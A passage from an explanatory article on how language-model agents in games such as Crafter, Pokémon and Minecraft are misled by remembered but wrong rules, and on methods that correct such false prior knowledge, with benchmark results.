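Combining altered rules with disguises could separate the effect of false priors from that of difficulty. An experimenter could keep Crafter's rules and vary only the names across three versions. The first uses the usual names. The second gives trees and stones meaningless names such as "dax" and "wug". The third shuffles the familiar names, so that the thing called "stone" gives wood by hand and the thing called "tree" requires a pickaxe.

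The three versions would be equally hard for an agent that didn't know any of these words, because any strategy that works in one works in the others once the names are changed. They differ for a language model because its prior knowledge helps with the usual names, is of little use with the meaningless ones, and misleads it with the shuffled ones.

In a hypothetical example, an agent scores 60 with the usual names, 45 with meaningless ones and 20 with shuffled ones. Correct memory then adds 15 points, and false memory lowers the score by 25. An experimenter who compared only the usual and shuffled versions would find a drop of 40 points and might blame all of it on false memory, although 15 of those points come from the loss of useful knowledge.

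*Mars* comes close to this with an option that shuffles what each kind of block yields. But it also changes which tools the agent needs and what mining leaves behind, so the altered game may be harder or easier than the original.

One weakness of the method is that a model may find "dax" harder to keep track of than "tree" because it's an odd word, which would make correct memory look more helpful and false memory less harmful. The agent may also recognise Crafter despite the meaningless names, as models recognised tic-tac-toe, and use its prior knowledge of the game. Training DreamerV3 on all three versions would be a useful check that they are equally hard, though it wouldn't solve either problem. In a game with graphics, the experimenter would have to shuffle the pictures along with the names.

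### Tests that are still missing

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of *Mars* with models from 2025 or 2026. Its results come from a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose average reward fell from 3.6 to 0.7 when survival and task rules changed. Newer models may well adapt better, since the strongest ones revised their ideas during play in *Learn2Play Bench*. But the games in that benchmark had no familiar version, and what the models knew about the disguised games was still correct, so neither result shows how a current model copes when a game it knows well has different rules.

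A rearranged Pokémon game would be a direct test. The version qingze proposed would keep FireRed's graphics and engine, so that the model's memory of the route would mislead it. By early September 2026, qingze had posted runs with other games and models, including Kimi K3 playing FireRed, but none with the rearranged game.

The result would depend on how the map is rearranged. If the new route to the first badge is twice as long, an agent with no memory of FireRed will also take longer. Swapping the names and appearance of towns without changing the roads between them would keep the distances the same. An agent that heads north for Viridian City and arrives somewhere else would then lose time only because it remembered the old map or because it no longer had a correct one to rely on. A third run, with town names and buildings that appear in no Pokémon game, would help distinguish these two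 causes.

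## Ways to correct wrong prior knowledge

The simplest way to stop an agent from following a remembered map is to tell it to ignore what it remembers. This instruction changes only the context, so the map remains in the model's parameters and the agent still has to work out which of its ideas come from the map.

### Playing as a newcomer

For Gemini's second run of Pokémon Blue, the developer prompted the model to play as if it were new to the game, because it had lost so much time to false memories such as the Tea. The first run took more than 800 hours, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*, and the second took 406. But the prompt wasn't the only change. The developer writes on the Gemini Plays Pokemon page that the second run was a test of all the improvements from the first and would be fully uninterrupted, whereas the developer had stepped in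 several times during the first. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* mentions one of these interventions, a hint that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. Nobody appears to have run the same model and harness with and without the newcomer prompt, so it is unknown how much of the roughly 400 hours saved was due to the prompt.

The developer later raced two of Google's models through another game in the same harness, and wrote about it in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. The instructions again told the agent to rely on what it observed and not on its training data, which might be invented or describe another version of the game. The agent struggled with a puzzle in which switches open and close shutters, but when the developer asked the model about the puzzle several times in a separate chat, it gave the correct solution most of the time. The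 developer saw this as a drawback of the instructions and concludes that a prompt can mask what a model learned in training.

That may well be right, but a direct question in an empty chat is also easier than the same problem in the middle of a long game. In a discussion thread of the same name, which alphabetting opened, readers pointed out that the developer had not tried the race without the instruction, and that there was only one run per model. One of them suggested editing the game so that the switches have a different solution. If the agent then tried the standard solution first, it would still be playing from memory despite the instruction. (Repeating such a run is expensive. Another reader estimated the cost of Gemini 3 Pro's at $22,560, though that prices all 1.88 billion tokens as output, so it is probably too high.)

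A newcomer prompt affects both true and false memories, and it doesn't reliably suppress either. qingze's agent had a similar instruction and still wrote down Oak's Parcel. If the prompt worked perfectly, the agent would lose its knowledge of the route along with its memory of the Tea, and in qingze's comparison, remembering the route seemed to help considerably. The agent would lose less with a narrower instruction, such as that items may differ from other versions but the controls and battles do not. However, whoever writes that instruction must already know what differs.

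### Writing down rules during play

An agent that has to find out for itself what differs can at least keep a record of what it learns. Tang and colleagues built such an agent for *Mars*, with a method they call induction from reflection:

1. The model chooses a task, such as placing a table, and splits it into smaller goals.
2. For each goal, it chooses actions one at a time until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time.
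3. Whatever the outcome, it then has to look back over what happened and propose rules that would explain it, such as "mining stone yields diamond".
4. The harness adds these rules to a library, which the model reads whenever it chooses a task, makes a plan or picks an action.
5. The harness also saves plans that worked. When a plan fails, the model explains the failure to itself and makes another.

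For comparison, Tang and colleagues ran the same agent without steps 3 and 4, so that it kept only its successful plans. They call this version the skill library. Both versions had five episodes to learn in, while the simpler ReAct agent had none. The overall scores were:

| Rules that differ from Crafter | ReAct | Skill library | Induction from reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 8.3% | 13.0% |
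| Terrain | 7.6% | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Survival | 8.0% | 9.7% | 11.0% |
| Tasks | 4.6% | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Terrain and tasks | 3.8% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Survival and tasks | 1.3% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| All three | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Written rules helped most where the task rules had changed, raising the score from 1.5% to 6.9%. Tang and colleagues think the skill library did badly there because it keeps only successes. If an agent fails to get wood from a tree, nothing in its library stops it from planning the same thing again.

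But much of that gain only reverses the loss caused by the skill library, which scored lower than ReAct in the same world. Induction from reflection averaged a reward of 5.6, compared with 5.0 for ReAct, a difference of about half a standard error over nine trials. So it isn't clear that five episodes of writing down rules helped the agent more than reasoning one step at a time.

The agent also missed most of the rules. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare its library with each world's real rules, and the library contained about 28% of them. Terrain rules were the easiest to discover and task rules the hardest. A few rules can still make a large difference, since an agent can build a table if it knows only that stone yields diamonds and that a table requires two diamonds.

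The method failed when all three groups of rules changed. It scored 0.6%, above the skill library but below ReAct, and all the rewards were so close to zero that the order could be chance. Tang and colleagues suggest that five episodes were too few, that the agent explored inefficiently, and that it often misjudged the causes of events. In a world where stepping into water is fatal, an agent may also die before it has seen much that is useful to record.

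The *Mars* paper proposes that future agents use the rules they already know to guess others. For example, an agent that finds that lava is safe might guess that water is dangerous. That guess would be reasonable in *Mars* because gains and losses have to balance there, but in most modified games it would be another unfounded belief.

In standard Crafter, where the model's prior knowledge was correct, the method did not visibly hurt performance. Its score was higher than the skill library's, and its average reward was about one standard error higher. The method required an extra round of reflection after every goal.

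### Recalled recipes as hypotheses

A model that infers new rules by reflection still has its old memories and must choose between the two. Another approach is to write the memories down before play begins, mark them as unconfirmed, and have an ordinary program track which ones have been confirmed in the environment.

Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, did this with an agent for Minecraft called DECKARD. In Minecraft, most items require other items. To make a stone pickaxe, a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone, a crafting table, and sticks, all of which start with logs. Before training, Nottingham and colleagues had Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, write out the requirements of 391 items. The agent then repeated two phases:

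1. In the "Dream" phase, the program lists the items that the agent has never obtained but that should be one step beyond those it has. If there is a target item, it keeps only those on the predicted path to the target, and then picks one.
2. In the "Wake" phase, the agent gathers the predicted ingredients and tries to obtain the item. If it succeeds, the program marks the item as verified and records how the agent actually got it.
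3. If the agent has tried every item on the list a set number of times without success, the program stops giving priority to the predictions. The agent then also explores from any item it has already verified.

Codex's recipes had the right ingredients for 66% of the items, and both the right ingredients and the right quantities for 55%. Codex also wrongly treated glass as something players could collect without crafting, an error the agent found and corrected.

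Even so, the recipes saved a lot of time. DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps, compared with 32 million for the same agent without Codex. The agent without the recipes took longer mainly because it learned to collect an average of fifteen different materials on the way to the pickaxe, most of which it didn't need.

Nottingham and colleagues also started from correct recipes and introduced errors by deleting requirements or adding sand as an ingredient. The errors slowed the agent down, but even with many of them it remained faster than the version without recipes. However, these errors were random, and collecting unneeded sand only gives the agent extra work. A recipe from a neighbouring version of the game could send the agent after something it can't get at all.

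### Counting failures

DECKARD can stop pursuing a false recipe, but it never replaces it with a better one. When an attempt fails, it also can't tell whether the ingredients were wrong or the agent used them incorrectly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, built the agent XENON to address both problems.

They started from recipes by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, which were much worse than Codex's. Only 8% were exactly right, and 8% of the items the model listed don't exist in Minecraft. XENON corrects them as follows:

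1. There are three ways to obtain an item: mining, crafting and smelting. For each item and action, the program counts successes *S* and failures *F*.
2. It rules out an action for that item once *F* ≥ *S* + 2, and no longer offers it to the model. If an action has worked before, the program reuses it without asking the model.
3. Once it has ruled out all three actions, it concludes that the recipe is wrong, deletes it and resets the counts.
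4. It writes a new recipe from the ingredients of items that have similar names and that the agent has already obtained. The quantities increase with each revision.
5. After several revisions, it marks the item as one that may not exist and removes it from every recipe that includes it. In case the item is real after all, its own recipe becomes eight of each material the agent has used so far.
6. Whenever the agent obtains an item, the program replaces the recipe with what the agent actually used.

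Suppose the model's recipe for an iron nugget lists iron ore, when the item requires an iron ingot. With only ore in its inventory, the agent fails six times, twice each at mining, crafting and smelting. The program then looks up similar items, such as the iron shovel, and adds their ingredients, which include ingots. The next crafting attempt works, and the program corrects the recipe based on the ingot the agent used up. With the published settings, an item that doesn't exist would lead to about 18 failed attempts before the program stopped relying on it.

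Lee and colleagues tested whether a model could correct its own recipes and actions by describing the failures to Qwen and asking it to fix them. Qwen gave the same recipe for the iron nugget again after being shown that it had failed. When asked why mining a nugget hadn't worked, it attributed the failure to a lack of iron ore, although the inventory it had just read contained two pieces, and then chose mining again.

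Lee and colleagues tested all this in a text version of Minecraft in which valid actions always succeed, and changed the ingredients or the required action for some items. XENON learned about 97% of the 67 target recipes with or without these changes. When they replaced only its method of correcting recipes, the results were:

| Method of correcting recipes | Normal ingredients | Changed ingredients |
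|---|---|---|
| XENON's program | 97% | 97% |
| The model corrects itself | 57% | 30% |
| No correction | 53% | 13% |

When the required actions had changed, the success rate was 12% whether or not the model could correct its choice of action. Lee and colleagues conclude that self-correction is unreliable, which seems fair for this model. In a simpler cooking game, however, self-correction raised the success rate to 75%, compared with 9% for a version of DECKARD and 100% for XENON. The model has 7 billion parameters, and a current frontier model would probably do better, but nobody is known to have repeated the test with one.

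XENON did less well when the agent's movements were unreliable. In a visual version of Minecraft, with a weak program controlling the character, XENON learned only about 60% of the recipes. It learned none of the recipes for devices that use redstone, a mineral, because the character couldn't gather enough materials to test them.

The counting rule explains part of the difficulty. If the right action fails half the time because the character is clumsy, its first two attempts will both fail one time in four, and the program will rule it out. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to one in eight, but rejecting a wrong recipe then takes nine failed attempts instead of six.

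The method also depends on Minecraft having only three actions to rule out and an inventory that clearly shows whether the agent got the item. A search for the Tea has no such clear point of failure, because the agent can always try another house. A harness could create one by counting the search as a failure after, say, 200 steps.

### What to carry over between attempts

The two Minecraft agents keep their knowledge in a table, which suits recipes. Knowledge of most environments doesn't fit a table, so agents usually keep it as text. Li and colleagues used the invented games in *Learn2Play Bench* to compare six methods that differ in how much of this text they condense, with the same model for every method in each comparison. The scores below are the peak score averaged over the games and the gain from early to late episodes.

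| Method | What later episodes receive | Kimi K3, peak | Kimi K3, gain | Claude Opus 5, peak | Claude Opus 5, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Complete records of earlier episodes | 63.3 | +16.9 | 60.9 | +11.4 |
| EvoTest | A rewritten prompt and a program that extracts the game's state | 62.4 | +1.8 | 66.1 | +9.4 |
| Reflexion | Short lessons from each episode | 61.6 | +14.8 | 64.8 | +11.6 |
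| ReasoningBank | Reusable lessons from successes and failures | 59.9 | +8.3 | 60.2 | +12.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Procedures from successful episodes only | 56.1 | +4.8 | 50.7 | +0.7 |
| Naive | Nothing | 54.7 | +0.3 | 53.4 | −5.1 |

With Kimi K3, the complete records did best, although EvoTest had the same average over all episodes. Li and colleagues argue that condensing experience can turn a half-understood event into a rule, while the full record lets the model reconsider. Their example is the false rule an agent wrote in Gemforge. An agent that kept the full record could have seen that the rule was based on a single failed combination.

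The results with Claude Opus 5 support this less well. EvoTest had the highest peak and average, even though the false rule in Gemforge came from an EvoTest run with the same model. Three other methods had larger gains than EvoTest. Perhaps a stronger model writes better rules, so an occasional bad one matters less. With three trials per game, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

Keeping only successes was the one choice that did poorly with both models. Agent Workflow Memory barely improved on keeping nothing, and with Claude Opus 5 its peak was lower than with nothing kept. The skill library in *Mars* had the same defect. For an agent with a false memory, failures are the valuable part of the record because they contradict the memory.

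Complete records also become too long. Li and colleagues drop the oldest episodes when the context is full, and Gemini tended to repeat old actions when its context grew very long. A compromise is to store each rule with the evidence for it. The note "blue plus red failed once, other pairs untried" is about as short as "avoid blue", and an agent that reads it later can see how little evidence supports the rule. None of the six methods does this systematically, so its benefit is a guess.

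### Training agents to explore

Notes help only if the agent tries things that its memory doesn't suggest. Liu and colleagues found that agents often don't, and that the usual training method, GRPO, can't teach them to if they never succeed. GRPO has the agent attempt a task several times and scores each attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

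Training makes the actions in attempts with above-average reward more likely. If every attempt fails with the same reward, none is above average, and the model learns nothing. An agent that looks for the red light bulb in the same wrong room every time can therefore keep failing indefinitely.

EMPO² changes the training in three ways. After each attempt, the model writes a tip for itself, and some later attempts receive up to ten relevant tips. The model also earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, equal to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of similar states seen so far, so that even failed attempts differ in reward. Finally, some updates remove the tips from the prompt and train the model to take the same successful actions without them, so it should no longer need the tips after training.

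EMPO² scored 128.6% higher than GRPO on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, and 11.3% higher on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The gain may be smaller on WebShop because shops work much as a model expects, so exploring adds less, or because GRPO left less room for improvement there. The model trained with EMPO² also adapted to unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts, using tips but no further training.

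These results show that developers can train agents to explore more, but not that such agents abandon wrong prior knowledge more readily. To test that, Liu and colleagues would have to put the trained agent in a familiar environment with altered rules. The tips also aren't always useful. For example, one published tip tells the agent that it is in the hallway and needs "to find a way".

Training also turns what the agent learned into prior knowledge. If the environment changes later, the model will retain the old rules just as it retains an old walkthrough, and they can't be removed by deleting a note. The habit of exploring may carry over to other environments, but the facts may not. Only people who can train the model can use this remedy, which rules out most users of commercial models.

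### Checking before acting

An agent can easily catch some false memories by checking the environment before it acts. For example, it can read a library's version number before writing any code. One version check can cover many claims, so it is more efficient than checking each claim separately. If an agent writes 20 calls from memory, each 95% likely to be right, and each wrong call wastes two steps, it will lose two steps on average. A one-step check that prevented all of these errors would save one step on average, even though none of the errors is serious.

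Giving the agent a version number won't prevent every error, because the agent also has to remember what belongs to that version. The models that Misra and colleagues tested still failed many problems when the prompt named the version. It is safer to check the installed library. In Python, the built-in `help` function usually prints a function's parameters and documentation from the installed copy.

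Trying an action can also serve as a check, but only if a failed attempt has minor consequences. Offering the guard a lemonade takes a few steps, whereas in the most heavily altered *Mars* world, stepping into the water to see whether it is safe would end the episode. When an action could destroy something, the agent should look for a read-only check, such as listing the files that a command would delete.

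The best evidence that checks help in the games of *Learn2Play Bench* is indirect. The coding harness OpenCode lets the model reread earlier feedback, run calculations or check a plan before it acts, whereas the six memory methods follow fixed steps. Kimi K3 peaked at 68.5 with OpenCode and 63.3 with the best of the six methods, and Claude Opus 5 peaked at 74.5 and 66.1. Kimi K3's gain over the episodes was almost the same with OpenCode as with complete records, so OpenCode may have helped it to play better more than to learn better. Li and colleagues didn't test the checks separately from OpenCode's other features.

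A check can't catch a wrong memory if it relies on that memory, as a test that an agent writes for its own work may. An agent is also least likely to check what it feels sure of. A harness can therefore run some checks itself, for example by listing the installed versions at the start or refusing to delete a file that the agent hasn't opened. These checks add overhead even when the agent doesn't need them.

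### The price when the memory was right

Most of what a model remembers about a well-documented environment is probably true, so a remedy's drawbacks when the memory is correct can matter more than its benefits when the memory is wrong.

| Remedy | Cost when the memory is right | Evidence about that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer prompt | The agent may not use knowledge it needs | One puzzle in Pokémon Crystal |
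| Induction from reflection | A round of reflection after every goal | No loss of score in standard Crafter |
| Recipes as hypotheses | Little, unless bad luck rules out a true recipe | XENON learned 97% of unaltered recipes |
| Complete records | More text to process at every step | No test in familiar games |
| Training for exploration | The training itself, and perhaps needless exploring later | No test in familiar games |
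| Checks before acting | The steps each check takes | No separate test |

Testing a recalled claim is usually better than ignoring it. Suppose the claim is right with probability *p*, testing it takes *t* steps, and finding the answer without it takes *u* steps. An agent that ignores the claim always takes *u* steps. An agent that tests it first takes *t* steps, plus another *u* if the claim is wrong, for an average of *t* + (1 − *p*)*u*. Testing is therefore better whenever *t* is smaller than *pu*. If a test takes 6 steps and a search takes 60, the claim has to be right more than 10% of the time. Codex's recipes were right much more often than that. Only 8% of Qwen's were exactly right, which would be just below the threshold, although a recipe with some of the right ingredients also shortens the search.

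The calculation assumes that the agent stops after *t* steps, which Gemini didn't do with the Tea. If the agent spends 600 steps on a false memory when a search would have taken 60, it would have done better to ignore the memory, however likely it was to be right. A limit on failed attempts, like the one in XENON, keeps *t* small without requiring the agent to know *p*. When the agent reaches the limit, the harness also has to delete the claim from the agent's goals and notes, or the agent may start the same search again.
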